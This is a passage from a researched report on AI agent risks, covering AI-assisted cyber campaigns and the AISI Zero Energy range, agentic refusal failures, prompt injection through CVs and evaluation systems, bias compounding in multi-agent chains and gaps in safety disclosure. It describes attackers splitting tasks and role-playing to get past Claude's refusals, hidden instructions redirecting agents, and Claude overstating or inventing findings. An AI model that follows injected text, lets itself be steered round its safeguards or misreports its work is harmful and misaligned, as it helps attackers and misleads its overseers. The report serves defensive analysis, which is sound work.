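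Claude's errors also slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is good evidence that agents increase the scale of attacks, but weaker evidence that they give attackers new abilities, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The 80–90% figure measures work, not results, and Anthropic didn't estimate how many of the break-ins a human team would have managed alone. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

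### Larger cases in 2026

Within a year, other attackers were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found the same methods among every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

Some of these operations reached many more victims than the 2025 campaign. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Another breach reached thousands of customer organisations. A Russian-speaking espionage group used agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted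 about 50 organisations, and some of its research ran while its members were away. In Europe, a single hacktivist took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

The hacktivist's case best fits the argument about accomplices, because Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk actors now stand out by how they orchestrate AI systems rather than by their technical skill. But Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable, and describes them as atypical. ShinyHunters was also carrying out large thefts before it had agents. The case studies don't show how much less the attackers would have done without AI.

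Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view, because it hears from victims whichever model the attacker used. In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that by 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using freely available agent software built for security testing.

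The NCSC added that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't do. The agents were only faster, cheaper and more thorough. This roughly fits the cost argument. However, some AI-assisted attacks may have replaced ones the same people would have carried out by hand, so the total number of attacks may have risen by less than the number of AI-assisted ones.

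### The Zero Energy test

A test in late 2026 suggests that agents can do more than repeat known attacks cheaply. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can break into them without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for AISI's hardest range so far.

The Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak route planted for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs for the two OpenAI models that succeeded. A third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

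| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline is how long GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took, at a cost of about $50. Progress was already quick before this. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

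Several conditions made the Zero Energy test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies', which left less to search but fewer ways in.

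Twelve successes in 12 runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could be as low as about 78% ($0.05^{1/12}$) at 95% confidence. That is still very high, but it applies to one network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class.

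The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If agents can find new routes into well-defended networks, the assumption that they are no better than a person at each step may understate how much they help many attackers. Reducing the resources needed for each attempt mainly raises the likelihood of an attack, but access to hardened networks could also raise its severity, because organisations tend to protect their most valuable systems best.

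### Fraud, biological weapons and physical limits

Agents are unusually well suited to hacking because most of the work happens on computers. To some extent, the same is true of fraud. A romance scam can take weeks of messages per victim, so a gang without agents can pursue only as many people as its staff can write to. Agents remove much of that limit. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps and a separate group that automated opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces.

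A fraudster who uses agents still has to get the money out, and banks can delay a transfer, freeze an account or require a real person to complete an identity check. The group that automated its account opening also tricked victims into completing these checks, then used their verified sessions. Because of these obstacles, agents can increase the number of people a gang contacts by much more than they increase its income. To measure the difference, researchers would need to compare a gang's takings before and after it adopted agents.

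Physical work is a much larger obstacle to biological weapons. An attacker needs suitable materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and experiments take time no matter how quickly somebody plans them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 release of anthrax in Tokyo caused no confirmed infections.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of how much an agent could speed up such a project:

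$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Here w is the share of the work that the agent can't do, s is how many times faster it does the rest, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. If laboratory work took up 80% of the time, even an infinitely fast agent would make the project only 1.25 times faster. People did 10–20% of the work in the espionage campaign, so the limit there is a speed-up of 5 to 10 times.

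This is only partly reassuring. The formula measures speed, but an agent might also help somebody avoid mistakes that would have ended the project. Contract laboratories and laboratory robots could take over some of the physical work, which makes it more important for suppliers to check who their customers are. The possible harm is also so large that a small rise in likelihood matters. The experts in the Delphi survey rated weapons and cyberattacks together, so their 21% estimate for a catastrophe doesn't distinguish between them.

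There is some evidence of attempts. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO in September 2026 reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger safeguards to its latest models. Such research is several difficult steps away from a weapon, and a safeguard that works at the planning stage can stop a project before the physical obstacles arise.

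### Refusals in chat and in agents

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly on examples where the harmful output is text. In 2024, the benchmark AgentHarm found that leading models complied surprisingly often with malicious requests that involved using tools. Newer studies try to isolate the effect of working as an agent by testing whether it makes the same model less likely to refuse.

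*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested each harmful request in three similar versions, one as a plain chat message and two as tasks for a model with tools. The models refused 44–76% of the chat versions but often carried out the same requests when given as tool tasks. Even in chat, the model that refused least complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

The effect also appears in models that process images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found more refusal failures with tools than without them on three benchmarks, for both open and proprietary models. The paper suggests two causes. As tool results accumulate, the harmful purpose of the original request becomes less prominent in the text the model is processing. The model also focuses more on reporting what its tools found than on deciding whether to answer. Repeating the original request and image just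 before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals, which supports the first explanation.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. Researchers can record a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processes harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction":

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}$$

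A new request scores higher the further the model's activity lies along this direction, and a higher score means stronger features linked to refusal. Researchers can add parts of an agent's context, such as its instructions or tool descriptions, one at a time to see which lower the score. The paper's title suggests that the tool descriptions do. If so, developers may be able to recover some refusals by changing how they present tools to the model.

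Better training can also help. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failure rate by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals are therefore much more useful if the company also notices repeated attempts.

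All these tests probably overstate the protection against a careful attacker, because the requests they use are obviously harmful. The operators of the 2025 campaign gave Claude a false explanation and split the work into tasks that each seemed legitimate. A company has to look at the pattern across many requests to detect that.

### Turning someone else's agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the user and treat the documents as information, but does not guarantee this. A sentence in an email that an agent reads can therefore have the same effect as an instruction from its user.

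In the hiring example, a hidden instruction in one CV could lead the agent to forward other applicants' data before anyone notices. Refusal training offers little protection because forwarding a file is a normal request. If the agent also copies the instruction into its notes, it may follow it again in later tasks.

The more an agent reads, the more likely it is to encounter an injection that works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one outside document in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, and that these work 1% of the time. Somebody who pastes ten documents a day into a chatbot has about a 0.4% chance of at least one successful injection in a year, while an agent that reads 1,000 documents a day has about a 31% chance. A defence that stops 99% of injections may therefore not be enough for a busy agent. The severity of a successful injection depends mostly on what the agent can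 access and do.

Criminals have already used prompt injection to steal from AI companies. In a case Anthropic describes, a Russian-speaking group planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used to evaluate models automatically. The system exposed its credentials, including the keys the vendor used to pay for several companies' models. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but did not succeed.

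Stolen keys connect the two forms of misuse. A thief can sell them or use them to run malicious agents at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. The lone hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

Agencies in Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have warned in joint guidance that connecting a model to tools, memory and data feeds gives attackers more openings, and that agents with excessive permissions are a particular concern, Information Security Buzz reports. Narrow permissions are the most dependable remedy, because they limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. For example, an agent that sorts CVs doesn't need access to the payroll, and it could wait for approval before sending anything to a new address. Keys that expire quickly would also have given the hacktivist less than a month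 to operate.

### Defenders' agents and closed accounts

Defenders can also use agents, and they can fix flaws that they find before attackers do. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign.

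Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, while a defensive agent often gets no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a defensive agent works on live systems, where a faulty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business. Companies therefore want a person to assess each action, which loses much of the speed gained by using an agent.

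Chismon's argument is strongest for defending live networks. It applies less to finding flaws in software before release, because a defender's agent can attack a copy for hours and get the same clear feedback as a criminal's agent. Installing the fix is slower, since thousands of organisations have to do it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging further automation partly by whether somebody can reverse its actions. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a system of agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

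Ordinary security measures still work against many of these attacks. The NCSC believes standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen attackers' agents do. Current agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. The Zero Energy result is a reason for caution, because that network followed many of the standard practices and the models still got in.

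AI providers, unlike the victims, can cut off an attacker's agent. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 campaign as it found them during a ten-day investigation. The operators' role-play had worked at first, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. This is a disadvantage of agents for criminals, because thousands of requests leave a much clearer trail than a few questions to a chatbot. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

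Closing accounts works less well against stolen keys, because the provider first has to distinguish the thief from the customer. It doesn't work at all against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to The Decoder, the best open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

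If the seven-month gap held, criminals could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability, so this could take longer. Until then, the providers' safeguards give organisations some time to fix their own weaknesses.

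## Do agents make discrimination more likely or more lasting?

Discrimination, unlike malicious use, usually doesn't require anyone to want to do harm. A model trained on old hiring data can learn to score people lower because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, without anyone noticing.

An agent starts with the same bias as a chatbot running the same model, but it could make the problem worse in four ways. It makes decisions where a chatbot only gives advice. Its early choices, such as whom to search for, limit its later ones. Its memory can carry a guess about someone from one task to the next. When several agents work together, they can pass biased reasoning to one another.

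### From summaries to decisions

Models appear to be more biased when they make decisions than when they summarise. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 requests, such as a loan application or a job offer, each with arguments on both sides. They varied only the applicant's age, gender and background, and ran the tests in English and Dutch. They required the models to answer yes or no and recorded the probability of a yes.

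Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans, especially when the text stated these traits rather than implying them through a name. When the traits were stated in English, GPT-4o's average probability of a yes was 2.5 percentage points higher for African Americans than for European Americans. Most requests got a near-certain answer regardless of who was asking. On the 18 that didn't, the gap was 7.6 points, so the bias mattered most in borderline cases.

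In the other task, the models summarised the same requests. Huijzer and Chen removed words that revealed the person's traits and asked the model to decide from the summary alone. They found almost no difference between groups. The one significant effect, for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries, may have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that the summaries didn't leave out one group's strengths or dwell on another's weaknesses. It doesn't show that hiring with a chatbot is fair, because a recruiter normally sees the name too and may be biased. A chatbot that ranks candidates is also judging them, even if a person acts on the ranking. Agents therefore raise the risk mainly because companies use them for more decisions and review fewer of the results.

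### Mobley v. Workday

The difference between advising and deciding is central to the best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs say raises doubts about whether a person reviewed the applications.

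Workday was not the employer, but Mobley argues that it is liable as an "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and the term is unrelated to AI agents. In July 2024, the court let the claims proceed on a theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate.

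In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let most of the later additions to the lawsuit proceed, including a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. The hiring agent in the earlier example could create the same problem without any mention of disability, because it wrote a rule about career gaps into its own notes.

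The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify much broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also moved to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

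Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. These reports reveal little, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing from either set of employers. The plaintiffs say that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer per 13 applications. Comparing the two sets of employers' rejection rates would be more useful.

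The disputed features score and rank applicants or suggest past applicants to recruiters. If a vendor sold an agent that sent the rejections itself, the vendor would find it harder to argue that a recruiter had made each decision, though it could still say that the employer chose the criteria.

### Early choices and later ones

A hiring agent may decide which database to search, whose CV to open and whom to ask for more information before it scores anyone. Someone the agent never finds won't receive a rejection, so they are unlikely to complain.

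Small differences at each stage can add up. Suppose an agent fills a job in five stages, from searching for candidates to recommending one, and women get through each stage 95% as often as men. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a warning sign. But over all five stages, the ratio is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

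and the process as a whole fails. These numbers are invented, and a team of people could produce the same result. But five people may have different biases that partly cancel out, while an agent uses the same model at every stage. An auditor who checked only its final decisions would miss four of the five stages.

Search tools add their own bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "retrieval bias" for the tendency of systems that look up documents to find recent, well-documented material in widely used languages. In its example, someone asks about a benefit scheme in Santali, a language spoken mainly in eastern India, and gets an answer based on an English circular or no answer. An agent filling in the benefit application would carry that gap into every later step.

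The order in which an agent reads applicants can also affect which one it picks. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, found that swapping the order of two CVs significantly changed which one the model picked. If the order is random, this is unfair to individuals but not to any particular group. If the agent reads applicants alphabetically or by date of application, the same flaw could disadvantage people whose surnames or working hours put them in the weaker position.

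*AgentFairBench* (2026) was designed to detect some of these effects. Most earlier audits test a model on a single decision, but this benchmark places each decision inside an agent and varies how much software surrounds the model. It covers three areas, including hiring and lending, and also measures differences between groups in when the agent asks for more information. This measure is useful because a loan agent that demands extra payslips from one group makes borrowing harder for them, even if it eventually approves everyone.

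### Guesses that become facts

An agent's memory can turn a passing guess about someone into a lasting disadvantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "memory bias". In its examples, an agent once infers that somebody is "likely low income" or has "complained before", then applies that inference in every later interaction. The person can't easily correct the inference because it isn't in any official record they could ask to see.

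An agent's memory can concentrate errors on the same people without changing the error rate. Suppose a system serves 100 people, deals with each of them 20 times, and wrongly infers a low income 5% of the time. A chatbot without memory guesses again each time, so it makes about 100 errors, and 64 of the 100 people experience at least one. An agent that guesses once and keeps the answer without checking it also makes about 100 errors, but all of them affect the same five people. An audit that reports only average error rates would find no difference, even though those five people might see worse offers for years.

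The errors can also multiply when the agent remembers a rule about a group, as in the earlier example of a bad rule that affected 1,800 decisions in 90 days. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) introduces 3,776 test cases across nine kinds of bias for studying this. In some, the model estimates a person's salary percentile, and the sensitive trait is race. In others, it gives a "cultural fit" score, and the trait is religion. An agent could plausibly store either kind of judgment and reuse it in a later task.

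### An atlas of everyday bias

Personal agents make many small decisions that no anti-discrimination audit covers. A travel agent, for example, might book a flight with two stops because it assumes the user can't afford a direct one. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for biased decisions across everyday life. They started from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies people's daily activities, and had GPT-5.4 write scenarios with two reasonable options.

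For each scenario, the model played 20 characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. Alexander and colleagues then measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given option:

$$\text{DPD} = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is the share of group g that chose the option, and DPD is the demographic parity difference. In one scenario, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of every other ideological group, so the DPD was 0.75.

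The search found 506 scenarios with a statistically significant gap, covering all 17 of the survey's main areas of life. The same patterns recurred in unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

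Most of these choices are harmless individually. But Alexander and colleagues suggest that if an agent assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels, it might text a plumber without asking for a written estimate, or speak to a police officer without getting a case number. The user would then have less evidence to support a later refund request or complaint.

The 506 scenarios don't show how common such bias is, because the team was looking for it. When a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could write a new one up to three times. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, up to 19% of searches could turn up a significant gap by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the results, because when Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 scenarios on two other models, the groups came out in broadly the same order in more than 90% of them.

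A bigger limitation is that the model was playing characters whose identities it had been given. A real personal agent would have to infer the user's traits, and would have much more information about what that user wants. The atlas shows which stereotypes the models could rely on, but not how often deployed agents do so.

Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which scenarios most needed review. Each person saw two scenarios at a time and picked one, for a total of 8,010 choices. On repeated pairs, people agreed only 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even so, 36 scenarios clearly ranked above average and 34 below. The top scenario was about socialising before a job interview, and the bottom one was about reading to a child for longer at bedtime.

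People prioritized scenarios with higher stakes and those in which a whole group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. The area of life explained 6.4% of the variation in priority, so a list of high-risk sectors such as employment and health would have missed many of the cases that worried people.

Participants' explanations give reason to doubt that human reviewers would reliably catch bias. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another found it realistic. Some participants questioned results because they contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, one participant thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children.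 A person approving an agent's actions could similarly let a biased one through because it fits a stereotype they hold.

### Bias in chains of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents. For example, one might screen candidates, another check the reasoning and a third write the recommendation. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested whether the agents' different perspectives cancel out individual biases, and found that working together mostly amplified them.

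They adapted the 70 requests that Huijzer and Chen used. For each scenario, such as a work visa or a kidney transplant, they created three candidates of different ages, genders and races, and asked the agents to divide 100% probability among them. In the simplest test, four copies of a model worked in a chain. Each read the reasoning of all the agents before it, then gave its own probabilities and reasons.

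Li and colleagues measured how unevenly an agent divided the probability with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. Their formula is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} (2l-k-1)\,p_{(l)}}{k-1}$$

where k is the number of candidates and $p_{(l)}$ are their probabilities, sorted from lowest to highest. With three candidates, this is simply the highest probability minus the lowest. Equal probabilities give 0, and certainty about one candidate gives 1.

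In the paper's example, one agent gives the candidates 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the next gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The Gini rises from 0.4 (0.6 − 0.2) to 0.6 (0.7 − 0.1) under the formula. The paper prints 0.267 and 0.400 because its worked calculation divides by k (3) instead of k − 1 (2). The rise is 1.5-fold either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main measure, the "relative Gini", which divides each agent's average by the first agent's.

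The table gives the results for the chain of four identical agents and for a network of six agents with different roles, such as judge, doctor and summariser. The last two columns show the final agent's Gini divided by the first agent's.

| Model | First agent in chain | Fourth agent in chain | Relative Gini, chain | Relative Gini, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
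| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

In the chain, the Gini rose by 22% to 65% for seven of the eight models and fell by a fifth for Gemini-1.5-pro, although Li and colleagues describe the rise as consistent. These changes are modest in absolute terms. For GPT-4o, the average gap between the most and least favoured candidates grew from about 12 percentage points to 16.

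Connecting four of the networks in a row raised GPT-4o's Gini to 2.4 times its starting value, although about 70% of that rise came in the first network. Neither giving the agents different professions nor mixing two models prevented the increase.

In a chain of judge, analyst, reflector and summariser, the reflector evaluated the earlier reasoning. This helped for three of the eight models, where the reflector's Gini was lower than the judge's, but the summariser then raised it again.

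Li and colleagues think this happens because later agents treat earlier agents' reasoning as evidence. In several of their sample outputs, later agents repeat the first agent's argument almost word for word, which supports this explanation. The Gini coefficient also rose more when agents saw every earlier opinion than when they saw only the previous one. A company could therefore try giving a second agent the same CVs without the first agent's verdict.

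A single sentence from outside can also start the process. In a visa scenario, Gemini agents gave applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Li and colleagues then added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." The first agent moved to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next three settled on 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The added sentence clearly favours youth, although Li and colleagues call it neutral. An agent might find a similar sentence in a web search, so the same shift could happen without anyone intending harm.

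The experiment has serious limitations as a test of discrimination. Most of the models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The agents had to divide probability among three people even when they had no good basis for choosing. They were also prompted to consider age, race and gender, whereas a real employer would normally want an agent to ignore those traits.

The Gini also counts any preference as bias, whatever the reason. In the kidney scenario, the agents favoured a 50-year-old over patients of 80 and 90 because the younger patient would probably benefit for longer. That is a medical reason, though people disagree about whether it is fair. In a hiring scenario, GPT-4o marked down a man with "100 years of experience" because the claim looked like a mistake.

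A higher Gini doesn't show that any group did worse overall. If the agents favoured a different group in each scenario, the average Gini could rise while every group won equally often. Li and colleagues did check the final choices of one chain, using DeepSeek-V3, and found a preference for younger people, women and Black people. This suggests a real group bias, but it doesn't show that the chain increased it.

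More extreme probabilities also don't necessarily change the decision. An agent that always picks the top candidate would choose the same person at 60% as at 70%. The increase would matter if a company let its agents act alone above, say, 65% confidence and sent the other cases to a person. A case that the chain of agents pushed from 60% to 70% would then skip human review.

### The case for agents

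People discriminate too, and an agent could be fairer than the recruiter it replaces. In a field experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to major American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used the same method on 14 language models, with pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the human gap. The direction of the bias shifted in later models, and Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models after the initial stage may explain this. Newer models therefore don't simply copy human recruiters, but favouring Black applicants because of their names would also be discrimination.

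Consistency is another possible advantage. A recruiter may be harsher at the end of a long day, while the probability of a yes barely changed when Huijzer and Chen repeated 200 prompts with randomness turned off. But the order effect in *Can AI Judge You?* shows that a model can give the same answer to the same prompt and still treat equal candidates differently. A consistent bias can also do more damage than an erratic one because it disadvantages the same people every time.

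The strongest argument for agents is that companies can test them. If a quarter of applicants get a callback, a standard calculation shows that an auditor needs about 6,500 applications per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.12-point gap between two groups. No firm could secretly send its own recruiters 13,000 fake CVs, but an agent could process them in a day. Better methods may reduce the number of applications needed. *AgentFairBench* cites work by Hartmann and colleagues that reached the same accuracy as a standard sampling method with up to 40 times fewer queries.

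Companies can also try to correct the discrimination they find by changing the model's instructions. The best instructions in Huijzer and Chen's study told the model to ignore demographics, gave it the role of an unbiased expert and set out steps for reaching a decision. On average, they reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. Even that benefit may not carry over to real use. According to *AgentFairBench*, Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

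An audit of the model before it goes on sale can also miss biases that an agent picks up later. Two firms could buy the same hiring agent in January and have very different ones by June, because each agent has written its own notes. To catch these biases, a firm could regularly run matched CVs through a copy of its agent, with the current notes, search tools and other agents in place. If the test reveals a gap, the firm can delete the note that caused it, such as a rule about career gaps, and run the same CVs again.

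## Why is it harder to see what agents do and who is responsible?

A firm can delete a biased note from its hiring agent's memory only if somebody knows the note is there. A rejected applicant knows even less than the firm. She may not know that an agent read her CV, who built it, or whom to ask for the reason. These are transparency failures, and five kinds matter for agents:

- The agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI. Chatbots could already pass for people, but an agent can also email, book and buy from people who never chose to deal with one.
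- Its maker publishes little about it. People made the same complaint about models before agents. The length of a task makes no difference here, although an agent's maker has more to explain, such as its tools and permissions.
- Its reasons are obscure, or its account of its work is untrue. Nobody could fully explain a chatbot's answers either, but a long task gives the user many more steps to take on trust.
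- Its action log is missing or too long to review. This problem is mostly new, because a chatbot's user normally has the whole conversation on the screen.
- Several parties share responsibility: the model maker, the agent builder, the deployer and the user. The Workday lawsuit already involves a dispute over who made the hiring decisions, and an agent that uses more services brings in more parties.

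Long chains of actions therefore worsen the problems with explanations, logs and responsibility most.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The best evidence on what makers publish about their agents comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in 2026. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidate products, compared the list with other catalogues, and asked two experts on Chinese AI what the list had missed. Thirty products met their criteria: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

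Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in total, using documentation, websites, papers and demos. Each researcher covered the same fields for every product, and a colleague checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but they made substantive comments on only four products.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products, or 56%. Information was missing for only about 8% of the other 1,110 entries, so developers are much more open about their products in general than about safety. Nine of the 30 products had scores on capability benchmarks, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

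Only four products had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts just two.) For the rest, a buyer would have to rely on tests of the underlying model. Those tests are a poor substitute because models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when they have tools.

The team found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products tell users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this to their customers, so the employer in the hiring example would have to tell applicants. Websites often can't tell either. Six products imitate ordinary Chrome traffic, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Perplexity argues that its AI assistants work "just like a human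 assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. But a shop might reasonably want different rules for software that can place hundreds of orders an hour. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

The index is based on public documents rather than tests of the agents, which limits what it can show. An empty field means that the researchers found nothing, but the company may still have done the work. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested its agents' security but doesn't publish the results. A published policy doesn't prove that an agent follows it, either. The figure of 135 is therefore a good measure of what outsiders can learn, but only weak evidence of how safe the products are. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, calls safety disclosure "dangerously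 lagging". The data support that claim about disclosure, but they can't establish that the agents' safety is lagging too.

The AI Agent Index has no newer edition, so it is unclear whether this has improved. Its *Further Details* page still describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Some developers have published more since. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of malicious use by agents and of prompt injection in coding, browsing and computer use. But Anthropic already had the fullest entry in the index, so this is little evidence that other companies are catching up.

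### False reports of finished work

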